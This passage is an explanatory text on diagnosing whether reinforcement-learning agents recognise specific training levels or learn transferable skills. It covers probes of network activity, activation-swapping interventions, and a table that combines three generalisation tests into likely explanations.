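A shared network may also encode level information because the critic uses it. In one Procgen experiment, giving the policy and the critic separate networks reduced level information by 20 percent in the policy's network and increased it by 35 percent in the critic's, relative to a shared network. A probe of a shared layer can therefore find level information that mainly serves to predict reward.

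Sometimes the agent needs to know which version of a game it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) tested agents that had to find this out by exploring. A probe could not identify the version when the agents first visited a junction. After they had explored, the probe was right 97 to 100 percent of the time for agents with memory, but stayed at chance for an agent without it. In this case, the probe's ability to identify the version was a sign that the agent had learned the task.

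To show that a policy uses level identity, researchers have to change that information and watch the agent's actions. They could replace the network activity that the probe reads with the corresponding activity from another training level. If the agent switches to the moves it learned for the other level, the policy is using the identity. If its actions stay the same, either the policy ignores the information the probe detected, or the replacement missed other copies of it.

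### Combining the tests

The table below applies to an agent that plays its unaltered training levels well. It also assumes that an agent trained on the altered levels can play them, so difficulty alone does not explain a failure.

| New start on a training level | Scenery from another training level | Familiar pieces rearranged | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Makes the other level's moves | Fails | Level recognition |
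| Fails | Little effect | Fails | A habit tied to the usual path or arrangement of objects |
| Succeeds | Makes some of the other level's moves | Partly succeeds | General skill combined with memorised details |
| Succeeds | Plays worse, but not with the other level's moves | Succeeds | Transferable behaviour that is sensitive to scenery |
| Succeeds | Little effect | Succeeds | Transferable behaviour |

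The table has no column for the probe because high accuracy is compatible with every row. Accuracy near chance would be evidence against level recognition, although a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

An agent can also fit different rows at different points in the same level, so researchers should record results for each obstacle as well as for the whole level, and repeat the tests on several training levels.
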